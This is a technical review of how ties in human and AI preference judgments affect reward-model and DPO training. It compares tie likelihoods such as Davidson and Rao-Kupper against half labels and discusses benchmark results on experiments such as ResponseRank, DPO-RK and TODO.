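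Experiments with a correct answer can show which split is closer to the truth. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, Peirce and Jastrow (1885) tested each other's sense of pressure. A device pressed on the subject's finger, and the pressure either rose slightly and fell back or did the reverse. The subject had to say which, then rate his confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant he had no preference for either answer, so that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Of 3,389 answers with zero confidence, about 67% were right.

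*The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) compared forced and free choices more directly. Its 113 participants looked at pairs of lines and earned more money for choosing the longer one. The longer line was always 240 pixels long, and the other was between 210 and 239. In half of the 120 trials, participants had to choose a line. In the other half, they could also report indifference and let the computer pick a line at random.

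Participants picked the longer line in 5,167 of the 6,780 forced trials, but in only 4,708 of the same number of trials with the third option. The difference of 459 suggests that about 55% of the 842 indifferent answers would have been for the longer line in a forced trial, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If indifferent answers had split like the stated choices for the same pair of lines, 73% would have been for the longer line.

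The table compares both experiments with three predictions. The "faint impression" column assumes a Rao-Kupper judge who follows whatever slight impression they have when forced to choose.

| Judgments | Answers without a preference | Right when forced | Coin flip | Faint impression | Same split as stated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Smith, line lengths | 12% | 55% (estimated) | 50% | 54% | 73% |
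| Peirce, pressure | 63% | 62% | 50% | 64% | 85% |
| Jastrow, larger differences | 57% | 70% | 50% | 69% | 87% |
| Jastrow, smaller differences | 93% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 86% |

The faint-impression model fits all four rows and explains why the two experiments seem to disagree. When people rarely report ties, the impressions behind those ties are all very weak, so forcing a choice gives nearly random answers. Peirce and Jastrow, in contrast, used zero confidence for most of their judgments, including some based on a fairly clear impression. The last row is a weak test because almost every answer was at zero confidence, so the accuracy of those answers could hardly differ from the overall accuracy. Jastrow may also have had some help from an unconscious habit of tracking how many trials of each kind had occurred.

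If annotators behave like this, forced choice doesn't change the reward scale, contrary to Liu, Ge and Zhu's theorem, but dropping reported ties enlarges it. In all 12 pairs in Duffy and Smith's experiment, the longer line won a larger share of the non-tied choices when ties were allowed than of the forced choices. For the pair that differed by 7 pixels, the Bradley-Terry score difference is 1.05 with forced choices and 1.29 when ties are allowed and then dropped.

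The frequency of ties, by contrast, supports Davidson's model. The next table groups the pairs by difference in length and shows the fit of each model with one tie parameter for everyone.

| Difference in length | Reported ties | Davidson, ν = 0.20 | Rao-Kupper, θ = 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 pixels (five pairs) | 473 | 458 | 505 |
| 7–13 pixels (four pairs) | 272 | 285 | 267 |
| 15–30 pixels (three pairs) | 97 | 99 | 73 |

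The Rao-Kupper model predicts too few ties between lines of clearly different length, but this doesn't necessarily mean that individuals follow Davidson's rule. A few inattentive participants would add ties to these pairs, and so would a mixture of people with wide and narrow thresholds. The participants certainly differed, since 21 of them never reported indifference. Reward training also usually pools judgments from different annotators, so Davidson's formula might describe how often ties occur in a dataset even if each annotator has a threshold.

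Participants were also inconsistent in reporting indifference. Each participant saw each pair five times with indifference available as a third option. In 518 cases, a participant reported indifference for a pair at least once, but they did so all five times in only three of those cases. A single tie is therefore a noisy observation, much like a single win. Participants took longer over indifferent choices than over wrong ones, so they were not choosing indifference to save effort. More risk-averse people reported indifference more often, which suggests that the coin flip itself appealed to them.

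Unlike lines and pressures, which differ on one scale, chatbot responses differ in many ways at once. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies in which removing the neutral option changed the judgments people expressed, including those about options with both strongly positive and strongly negative features. A brilliant answer with one serious error is such an option. If annotators resolve these conflicts with a consistent rule, such as punishing every error, forced choices build that rule into the rewards.

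Some evidence suggests that forced choices are less reliable for real goods too. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, made some participants choose between goods and let others pay a small fee to put off the decision. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. People may have deferred mainly the hard decisions, which would raise consistency without improving any single choice. Dropping ties from a preference dataset has the same effect.

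### Indifferent people and divided people

When several people judge the same pair, their answers can average to a tie even when each person prefers one of the responses. In HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, when two annotators slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, the average was a third of a point, which rounded to zero.

Ties can help distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Daniel and John Ennis proposed a method for this in 2012, and *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) examines it. Researchers first measure how often people state a preference between identical products of a given type, a rate the Ennises call the identicality norm. If people then state preferences between two different products more often than the norm, but split evenly between the two, the population probably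 contains groups with opposite tastes.

Suppose identical responses produce 35% wins for each side and 30% ties, while two new responses, A and B, produce 40% wins each and 20% ties. Whether ties are split evenly or dropped, the estimated reward difference is zero in both cases. But under Davidson's model, the second result would arise if half of the annotators had a reward difference of 2.27 in favor of A and the other half had the same difference in favor of B. A language model trained on the average reward would then treat A and B as interchangeable, although nearly every annotator has a clear favorite.

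The method depends heavily on the norm. Jeon and colleagues mention earlier reports of a 40-20-40 division for identical products, and under that norm the second result would not be evidence of a divided population. Christensen and colleagues show that the Ennises' original test gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. They compared five other tests and found two that work well at ordinary sample sizes.

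For this check, reward datasets would need a tie option and a set of pairs with equivalent responses. Exact copies would be too easy to recognize in text, so a developer might use light paraphrases, though these could differ slightly in quality. Several judgments of the same pair would also help. If five annotators all report a tie, the responses are probably close in quality. If two prefer each side and one reports a tie, the annotators may disagree or may have been guessing.

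### Ties from AI judges

Language models that judge responses report far fewer ties than people do. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same 5,103 Search Arena comparisons. It called 4.25% of them ties, while users had declined to name a winner in 32%.

| | Users named a winner (3,475) | Users called a tie or marked both as bad (1,628) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 named the same winner | 66% | – |
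| GPT-4.1 named the other response | 32% | – |
| GPT-4.1 called a tie | about 2% | about 9% |
| GPT-4.1 named a winner | – | about 91% |

Differences in instructions explain part of the gap. GPT-4.1 was instructed to choose the assistant that best answered the question, and to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two very different answers of equal value don't meet that condition, and neither do two answers that fail in different ways. Users were given no definition of a tie, and they had a separate button for pairs of bad answers.

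Other judges have used the tie option even less. Liu, Ge and Zhu found that Llama 3 marked only about 0.5% of HH-RLHF pairs as ties and Qwen2 about 2%, although those pairs come from a different source. All three judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may behave differently.

A developer who replaced annotators with a judge like GPT-4.1 would change which pairs count as ties without intending to. Dropping the judge's ties would remove about 4% of these comparisons, but nearly 1,500 pairs for which users saw no winner would enter training as ordinary wins. Those pairs could still be useful if the judge's choices reflected slight but real differences in quality, but if the choices reflected a preference for longer or more confident answers, the reward model would learn that preference.

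## Training experiments on reward models

Researchers can test a way of handling ties by training the same network several times and changing only the labels. They usually judge the result by accuracy, the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the response marked as better. Accuracy can miss errors in the reward scale, and it doesn't measure how the model scores equally good responses, because every test pair has a winner.

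### Graded labels and the share of ties

To simulate ordinal feedback, Liu, Pan and colleagues labeled the 77,016 comparisons in Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K using scores from a larger reward model. That model had been trained on the same dataset, and its scores were so far apart that one response in nearly every pair had a win probability close to 100%, which would have left almost no ties. The researchers therefore divided every score difference by 20/3.

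Liu, Pan and colleagues' three-level rule labels a pair a tie with twice the probability that the weaker response would win. For a score difference of 10, the division lowers the stronger response's chance of winning from 99.995% to 82% and raises the chance of a tie from 0.01% to 36%. They tuned the divisor so that about half of the pairs would be ties and most preferences would be weak, as they are in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The tie rate therefore does not measure how often people find two responses equal.

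Their first experiment compared four kinds of label. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, whose prompts are new to the models, after training with the usual log loss and with a hinge loss. The hinge loss for a win is max(0, 2 − Δ), where Δ is the winner's lead, so it stops falling once the lead reaches 2.

| Labels | Llama 1B, log loss | Gemma 2B, log loss | Llama 1B, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
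| True probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| Three levels (win, tie, loss) | 80.2% | 85.8% | 76.2% |
| Two levels (win, loss) | 76.7% | 82.4% | 75.8% |

Under the log loss, most of the gain comes from adding the tie level, but part of it may come from more accurate win labels. If the three-level rule makes half of the pairs ties, about a quarter of the two-level labels named the weaker response as the winner, which the three-level rule never does.

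The results with the hinge loss are some evidence against that explanation. For a half label, the loss is ½(2 − Δ) + ½(2 + Δ) when the reward difference Δ is between −2 and 2. This always equals 2, so a tie has no effect until the difference exceeds 2 in either direction. The three-level labels still removed every wrong winner, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. Either it matters that ties pull the reward difference toward zero under the log loss, or the hinge loss is less sensitive to wrong labels.

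The second experiment varied the share of ties. Its wins came from pairs that the three-level rule had labeled as wins, so none of them had the weaker response marked as better. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

| Ties in training data | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% (1.8) | 83.2% (0.8) |
| 25% | 76.7% (0.9) | 84.9% (1.0) |
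| 50% | 75.5% (0.8) | 82.8% (0.1) |
| 75% | 77.5% (0.1) | 82.4% (0.8) |
| 100% | 44.2% (3.9) | 49.3% (1.6) |

Adding some ties slightly raised accuracy on pairs like the training data. There was no consistent pattern on RewardBench, where Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%.

Each tie in this experiment replaced a win. At 50% ties, the models trained on 16,384 wins instead of 32,768 and lost about one point or less, so either the ties made up for the missing wins or the models had more wins than they needed. The experiment did not measure the effect of adding ties to a fixed number of wins, which a developer who already has ties would want to know. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that dropping the ties would worsen results by leaving fewer pairs, but they did not test this.

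The reward scale also broke down without ties because the way they selected wins left no upsets in the training data to limit the reward differences. In the first experiment, the two-level labels did include upsets, and Llama's log loss was 0.574, compared with 0.571 after training on the true probabilities, so forced choices with realistic disagreement preserved the reward scale about as well as graded labels did. The losses in the two experiments are not comparable. Llama's loss of 0.33 with 25% ties in the second experiment is far below any loss in the first, probably because the second used more one-sided probabilities for scoring.

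### Learning from the strength of a preference

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used human judgments from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each of 10,461 comparisons. Each annotation is a clear preference, a slight preference or a tie. After removing long texts, they had 9,846 comparisons and set 2,000 aside for testing. For each training comparison they drew one annotation at random, then dropped the ties, which made up 26% of all annotations. About 5,800 wins and losses remained.

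Their method ranks comparisons by strength of preference. It applies the Plackett-Luce model to the reward differences, with an extra item fixed at zero in last place. Suppose that a strong preference has Δ = 2 and a weak one Δ = 0.5. The probability of the correct ranking is

e² / (e² + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.74 × 0.62 = 0.46.

Training raises this probability by making both differences positive and the first larger than the second. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula becomes σ(Δ), the Bradley-Terry model. Ties would fit naturally near the item at zero. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest treating ties as signs of a small difference, but did not test this.

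Llama 3.1 8B was trained 30 times for each version and tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with new prompts from people. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

| Source of the strength ranking | RewardBench 2 score | Change from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 | – |
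| "Clear" or "slight", as the annotator stated | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Time the annotator took | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |

The gain from stated strength could easily be chance (p = 0.414). It was small partly because a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength from the same annotator, so the method treated them as ordinary Bradley-Terry pairs.

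Agreement helped more. With it, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry's final score, but agreement requires four judgments per pair, so it needed 2.8 times as many judgments overall. When Kaufmann and colleagues instead used agreement as a fractional label in the Bradley-Terry loss, the gain was only 0.5 points (p = 0.314).

Human ties did affect the agreement version through its strength score, which counts a clear preference as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, subtracts votes for the other response, and divides by four. Two clear preferences and two ties therefore give 0.5, the same as four slight preferences. The agreement version, which had the largest gain, thus used the other annotators' ties as evidence of a weak preference, but the results do not separate the effect of ties from that of the other votes.

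Results on MultiPref's own test pairs depend heavily on the length of training. Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% accuracy after two passes through the data but only 70.9% after three. Stated strength reached 73.9% after three passes, three points better than Bradley-Terry after three passes but no better than Bradley-Terry after two.

### Margins and ratings for close pairs

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compare two preferences at a time and ask which is stronger. Their loss is

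−log σ(d_strong − d_weak),

where d_weak is the current reward margin of the weaker pair. The loss treats d_weak as a fixed number, so it changes only the stronger pair. If the margins are 1.5 and 1.0, the stronger pair gets a push of 0.38, compared with 0.18 under ordinary DPO. All of their experiments use DPO, so the rewards are those that the trained language model implies.

This method can use a close pair as a reference point without widening its margin. How often that happens depends on which pairs are compared. If pairs are matched at random, a pair whose preference is weaker than 90% of the others will be the stronger one in about a tenth of its comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues also tried a balanced version in which every pair was the stronger one twice. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using AI scores to decide which preferences were stronger.

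| Training | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Correlation with AI score differences | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | 0.29 | – |
| Balanced comparisons | 80.0% | 76.7% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Random comparisons | 71.1% | 78.9% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The balanced version was the most accurate on UltraFeedback because it got more of the close pairs right, though it got fewer of the clearer ones right. But its reward differences matched the AI scores least well, and its text won fewer comparisons than text from the random version. A larger reward model judged the comparisons, and a second, independent one gave the same order. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the balanced version overfitted to noisy labels on close pairs. When they replaced the strength labels with random ones, its accuracy rose slightly, so the gain probably came from training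 more often on close pairs, not from information about strength.

They also asked GPT-4.1 to compare the strength of preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs. It called 7.9% of these comparisons ties, which they dropped. A tie here means that two preferences are equally strong, even if both are very strong, so it is not evidence that any two responses are equally good. Training with these labels hardly changed accuracy (63.0%, compared with 62.8% for plain DPO), but the win rate was 62.2%.

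*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* handles close pairs differently, by estimating the probability of each rating for an individual response. Its models, based on Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters, were trained on 130,000 pairs and used ratings from 1 to 9. Replacing their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark results by 1.1–2.1%.

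In a second version, each response also has a quality level: bad (1–3), normal (4–6) or good (7–9). If both responses are good, the loss rewards only the rating pairs 8–7, 9–7 and 9–8, so a model that follows the labels can separate their average ratings by at most 2 points out of a possible 8. The levels thus cap the reward difference, which a margin loss does not do. The loss still requires the chosen response to get a higher rating than the other. If the model were certain that both deserved an 8, the probability of this would be zero and the loss would be infinite.

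The quality levels raised accuracy by 1.1–2.1 points on a benchmark of answers whose correctness can be verified, but lowered it on the original RewardBench. For general data, an AI model assigned the levels and people made simple corrections. The paper suggests that errors in these labels explain the mixed results.

The next table shows where the ties in these experiments came from. Only ResponseRank had ties that people reported, and it dropped them as training labels.

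| Experiment | Base model | Training pairs | Source of ties | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B | About 76,000, then 32,768 | Scores from a reward model | Half labels |
| ResponseRank | Llama 3.1 8B | About 5,800 after dropping ties | Human annotators | Dropped, but other annotators' ties lowered the agreement score |
| Adaptive margins | Llama 3.2 3B | About 60,000, then 5,000 | GPT-4.1, in the smaller experiment | Dropped |
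| Ordinal ratings | Qwen2.5 7B–72B | 130,000 | None | Every pair had a winner |

### What accuracy on clear pairs hides

Reward models that output decimal scores almost never give two responses exactly the same reward. *IdeaReward* (2026) found exact ties in about 1% of comparisons or fewer for its own reward models, but often in more than 40–60% for language-model judges limited to whole-number ratings.

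Benchmarks therefore need a rule for ties in a model's output, and the choice can change which model looks best. According to *IsoVRBench* (2026), published benchmarks usually exclude these ties when calculating accuracy. One video reward model, VisionReward, produced ties on 21% of pairs and got 71.3% of the rest right, which placed it second of nine. Counting its ties as errors lowers its accuracy to about 56% and its rank to seventh. Giving each tie half credit, the average score from a coin flip, puts its accuracy at about 67%.

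Neither rule tests whether a model recognizes equally good responses, but RewardBench 2 does, using a subset called Ties that contains questions with several correct answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,865 cases in the whole benchmark and 1,763 without Ties, so the subset has only 102. In the other subsets, each case has one good response and three worse ones.

An instruction for AI judges in *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) describes the aim: keep the scores of correct answers close together, and save larger gaps for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The Ties score checks whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and whether the smallest gap between a correct and a wrong answer exceeds the spread among the correct answers. Suppose that the question asks for a color of the rainbow, and two reward models give these rewards:

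| Answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (correct) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Indigo (correct) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Smallest gap between correct and wrong | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Both models rank the correct answer above the wrong one in all six pairs, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But Model Y fails the second check. It gives red a 98% chance of beating indigo, although both are correct, and gives indigo only a 65% chance of beating pink.

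Later training would amplify this error. Suppose that a language model initially gives all five answers equally often, and a developer trains it with β = 0.5. With Model X's rewards, it would end up answering "red" 2.2 times as often as "indigo". With Model Y's rewards, the ratio would be about 3,000. Raising β to 5 would lower Model Y's ratio to 2.2, but the language model would give the correct answer "indigo" only 1.1 times as often as the wrong answer "pink". In longer responses, the irrelevant difference might be a bulleted list or a confident tone, and the language model would learn to produce it almost every time.

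Multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same number would not change the result of either check. The Ties subset therefore cannot detect a uniform error in the reward scale, such as the one splitting causes under Davidson's model with ν = 1. It detects reward differences between equally good answers that are too large relative to the differences that matter.

Published scores on the subset vary widely. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), three standard reward models scored 5.5, 6.1 and 20.9 out of 100, each model's lowest result among the six subsets. The third scored 75.6 on Focus, another subset. In *BiArbiter* (2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues list a published score of 83.7 for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, and report 87.2 for the small scoring model they started from. These two results are not clearly different, because a score near 85 on 102 cases would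 have a standard error of about 3.5 points if each case simply passed or failed. *VERA* (2026) warns against comparing published Ties scores with results from judges that only select an answer, because the published score also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

Peng and colleagues then trained their model further, partly on preference pairs with a loss that encourages wider score gaps between good and bad responses. Its accuracy on the original RewardBench rose to 89.1% and its overall RewardBench 2 score stayed about the same, but its Ties score fell from 87.2 to 78.8.

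Information about strength of preference may have the opposite effect. ResponseRank improved on Bradley-Terry mainly in the Ties, Safety and Math subsets, and the gains were larger with annotator agreement than with stated strength. Kaufmann and colleagues take the improvement on Ties as a sign that agreement helps a reward model learn better-calibrated differences, even though the model's training pairs included no ties.

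## Training experiments on direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so a badly handled tie directly affects the language model's response probabilities. Researchers have tested ties in DPO on translations, summaries, math problems and fictional hotels. The results seem to conflict because the baselines treated tied pairs differently.

### What a tied pair does to the gradient

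Let A and B be two tied responses to a prompt x, and let d be A's reward margin over B. Training changes the model's parameters, which change d through the two log-probabilities. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters is

(slope of the loss with respect to d) × β × [∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x)],

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the parameters. The last two factors are the same for every treatment of ties, and β appears only once. The treatments differ only in the first factor, which is easiest to read with its sign reversed, as a push on d:

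- If the dataset records A as the winner, the push is σ(−d), which is always positive. If it records B, the push is −σ(d).
- With a half label, the push is the average of those two, ½ − σ(d), which equals −½ tanh(d/2).
- In DPO-RK, which puts d in place of Δ in the Rao-Kupper likelihood, the probability of a tie is a constant times P(A wins) · P(B wins). Raising d raises the log of the first probability at a rate of 1 − P(A wins) and lowers the log of the second at a rate of 1 − P(B wins), so the push is P(B wins) − P(A wins).
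- In DPO-D, which uses the Davidson likelihood, the probability of a tie is 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν), and the push is half of P(B wins) − P(A wins).

Chen and colleagues devised DPO-RK and DPO-D. The table uses their settings, θ = 3 and ν = 1, and includes clear wins for comparison.

| Label | Loss | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, with A recorded as the winner | DPO | +0.50 | +0.12 |
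| Tie, with B recorded as the winner | DPO | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Tie, with a half label | DPO | 0 | −0.38 |
| Tie | DPO-RK | 0 | −0.67 |
| Tie | DPO-D | 0 | −0.23 |
| Clear win for A | DPO | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Clear win for A | DPO-RK | +0.75 | +0.29 |
| Clear win for A | DPO-D | +0.50 | +0.27 |

The first and sixth rows are identical because DPO cannot distinguish a tie with an arbitrary winner from a clear preference.

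The half label, DPO-RK and DPO-D have no effect on a tied pair when the margin d is 0, so they act only after training on other pairs has moved d away from 0. Suppose the model learns from clear preferences that longer responses tend to win, and so gives the longer of two tied responses a margin of 2. At β = 0.1, the odds of the longer response against the shorter one are then e^20, or about 485 million, times what they were under the reference model. Training on the tie then reduces the margin.

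### Why the best margin on a tie is zero

If a share p of the labels for a pair favor A, the average DPO loss is smallest when σ(d) = p, which gives a margin of d = log [p / (1 − p)]. The same is true of Δ in a reward model. For a tie with a half label or a fair coin flip, p is one half, so the loss is smallest at a margin of zero. The tie probabilities in DPO-RK and DPO-D are also highest at a margin of zero.

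Putting the best margin back into the definition of d gives the odds between the two responses in the ideal model:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

When p is one half, the second factor is 1 for any β, so the ideal model keeps the reference model's odds. When p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the factor is 4^10, or about a million. If every label favors A, the loss keeps falling as the odds of A grow, so that pair sets no limit on how far the model moves from the reference.

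A tie therefore trains the model to keep the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two answers, whereas a clear preference trains it to change that ratio. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each a third. Training on a preference for A over C might give A 80%, B 15% and C 5%, for a KL divergence of 0.49 from the reference model. If the data also contain a tie between A and B, a model with the same 16-to-1 odds of A over C gives A and B 48.5% each and C 3%, and its KL divergence is 0.29. If ties linked all the possible answers, the ideal model would be the reference model.

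A tie constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If responses A and B both become ten times less likely, their margin is still zero, so the tie has no effect. This limitation matters for pairs with similar wording, where DPO can lower the probability of both responses.

### Translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain why ties kept their models closer to the reference model. In their main experiments on translation and summarization, they sampled several responses to each prompt (eight in the conference version), scored them, and called the two with the closest scores a tied pair. If scores follow a normal distribution, the closest two of eight differ on average by about 0.06 standard deviations, while the best and worst differ by 2.8. They then trained models with a range of β values and plotted task performance against KL divergence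 from the reference model.

Adding tied pairs to the training data for plain DPO, which needs a winner for every pair, made the models worse at both tasks. DPO-RK and DPO-D, trained with the same tied pairs, performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear preferences, but with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. They therefore performed better at any given KL divergence.

Comparing the models at equal KL divergence matters because β has a different meaning in each loss. On clear preferences, for example, DPO-D with ν = 1 and β = 0.2 is equivalent to plain DPO with β = 0.1, so a comparison at equal β would mix the effect of ties with that of weaker regularization toward the reference model.

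The training curves for Chinese-to-English translation show how ties disrupted plain DPO. Without ties, the margins on clear pairs grew, and the factor that scales each pair's gradient settled after about 500 batches. With ties, the margins on clear pairs grew much less, those on tied pairs barely improved, and the scale factors stayed large. This is what we would expect from the DPO gradient. If the winner of a tied pair is unpredictable, no model can get its average loss on such pairs below 0.69, and each new pair contributes a gradient with a scale factor of about 0.50 and an arbitrary direction.

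Chen and colleagues also measured margins on translations that the models had not trained on, again building clear and tied pairs from scores. They used the margins to classify each pair as a clear preference or a tie. The table shows the results at β = 0.1, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The first three rows use a classification rule based on the Rao-Kupper model, and the last uses one based on the Davidson model.

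| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Classified correctly | Clear pairs only | Tied pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, without ties | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| DPO-D | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 73.8% | 79.6% | 67.9% |

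The average margin on tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but large positive and negative margins cancel in an average, so the spread is more informative. The model trained without ties had a spread of 13.2 and usually gave one of two equally good translations a win probability near 100%. DPO-RK reduced the spread to 1.3.

Part of that reduction comes from a smaller reward scale, because margins on clear pairs shrank too. Dividing the spread on tied pairs by the average margin on clear pairs removes the effect of scale and gives 1.6 for DPO without ties, 2.0 for DPO with a winner for each tie, 0.45 for DPO-RK and 0.43 for DPO-D. The two tie models therefore helped to distinguish ties from clear preferences, while giving each tie a winner only made all margins smaller.

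They did little to improve the ordering of clearly different translations. If the margins follow a normal distribution, between 75% and 79% of clear pairs have a positive margin in each of the four rows.

The classification scores are harder to interpret because the rules apply fixed cutoffs to d. If a rule picks the most probable outcome, it classifies a pair as a tie when the margin is below 0.85 under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, or below 1.39 under Davidson's with ν = 1. A model with large margins will classify few pairs as ties even if it separates the two kinds of pair well, so some of the rise from 60.1% to 73.1% could come from the size of the margins alone. A fairer test would choose the best cutoff for each model on separate data. The scores also depended on β, falling at β = 1 to 58.5% for DPO-RK and to 50.1% for DPO without ties, which is no better than guessing on a set with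 equal numbers of each kind of pair.

### Half labels under another name

The experiments leave out an obvious control, plain DPO with half labels for tied pairs. The plain-DPO baseline gave each tied pair a winner, while DPO-RK and DPO-D both remove this false winner and introduce a likelihood for ties. The control would remove the false winner without introducing that likelihood. The conference slides by Chen and colleagues don't list such a version.

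DPO-D with ν = 1 is equivalent to half-label DPO with half the β, except that its loss is twice as large, a constant factor that common optimizers largely cancel. A DPO-D model trained at β = 0.1 is therefore in effect a half-label model trained at β = 0.05, and its margins have to be halved to put them on the half-label model's scale.

| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
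| DPO at β = 0.1, ties given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO at β = 0.05, ties given a half label (converted from DPO-D) | 2.3 ± 2.9 | 0.0 ± 1.0 |

The margins on clear pairs are almost the same, but the spread on tied pairs falls from 4.8 to 1.0. The difference in β probably explains little of this drop, since the spread when each tie was given a winner was 3.2 at β = 0.5 and 2.7 at β = 1.

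The main benefit that Chen and colleagues found thus comes from not giving ties a winner, and half labels are enough to obtain it without a new loss. DPO-RK and DPO-D reached similar task performance, so the experiments provide no evidence that the Rao-Kupper likelihood does better than half labels. Testing whether a tie likelihood adds anything would require a ν other than 1, ideally estimated from the data.

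### Two correct solutions and disagreeing metrics

The 2025 NeurIPS version adds two experiments in which ties have different origins. In one, Chen and colleagues trained a translation model on ALMA-R-Preference, a dataset of translations scored by several automatic metrics. They counted a pair as a tie if the metrics ranked its two translations differently. Both DPO-RK and DPO-D did better than DPO without ties on every metric. The comparison used each method's best result from five values of β.

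These ties are more like an annotator being unable to compare two translations than judging them equal. One translation may score much higher on one metric and much lower on another. Labeling the pair a tie still seems to have helped, which suggests that ties can be useful even when the two responses are not close on any one metric. Training the model on one metric's preference instead would presumably have made it worse on the other.

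The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solves 70.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, before preference training. Chen and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem. When all eight were correct, they drew two at random and labeled them a tie. After one pass through the data, the models trained with ties solved more problems than those trained with plain DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to "higher preservation of correctness", meaning that the models kept more of the right answers they already had.

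The rule for ties selects problems that the model has largely mastered. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight samples are correct 66% of the time, compared with only 6% at a success rate of 70%. When all eight are correct, the problem can't supply a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, so a developer who needs such pairs would leave it out. Ties put these problems back into training, where they keep the model from drifting toward one correct method over another. Some of the gain may come from the additional problems instead of the tie likelihood. A half-label version would not settle this, but a run that penalized drift on the same problems in another way could.

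### Thresholds also change the clear preferences

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) independently developed a version of DPO with three outcomes. Its tie model has the Rao-Kupper form, so its losses match those of DPO-RK. For a clear preference, the loss is −log σ(d − α), where α is log θ in the notation used so far. They needed no new annotation to obtain ties because, as they point out, preference data already contain many pairs with little discernible difference between the responses.

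In experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, TODO reportedly modeled preferences better than DPO, both on data like the training set and on other data. It also did well on reasoning tasks and on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. TODO gave strong results even when the training data contained no ties. On such data it differs from DPO only in its threshold, so some of its advantage must come from how it treats clear preferences.

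The threshold increases the loss gradient from each win and makes it shrink more slowly during training. With θ = 3, a win at d = 2 has a gradient of size 0.29 with respect to d, more than twice the 0.12 of plain DPO. A developer could get the same effect without any ties by subtracting a fixed margin from d in the loss. Meta used a similar margin loss for Llama 2's reward models, but its margin grew with the strength of the annotator's preference. To measure what the ties contribute, a study has to train with the same threshold loss twice, once with the tied pairs and once without them.

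Liu, Ge and Zhu used DPO to train a language model with 160 million parameters on HH-RLHF. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4% when they replaced the Bradley-Terry model with the Rao-Kupper model. The only ties were either the 847 that Llama 3 marked or the 3,553 that Qwen2 marked.

There were probably too few ties to cause the gain of seven percentage points. At θ = 5, each clear preference exerts a push of 0.83 at the start of training, or about 133,000 in total over the dataset's roughly 160,000 pairs. A tie's push never exceeds 1, so the 847 ties could contribute at most 0.6% of that total, and the 3,553 ties at most 3%. At the start they contribute nothing, because all the margins are zero. The threshold, however, increases the push from every clear preference by two thirds. A small model that had learned very little, with an accuracy barely above the 50% expected by chance, could easily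 benefit from stronger pushes, and a higher learning rate might have had the same effect.

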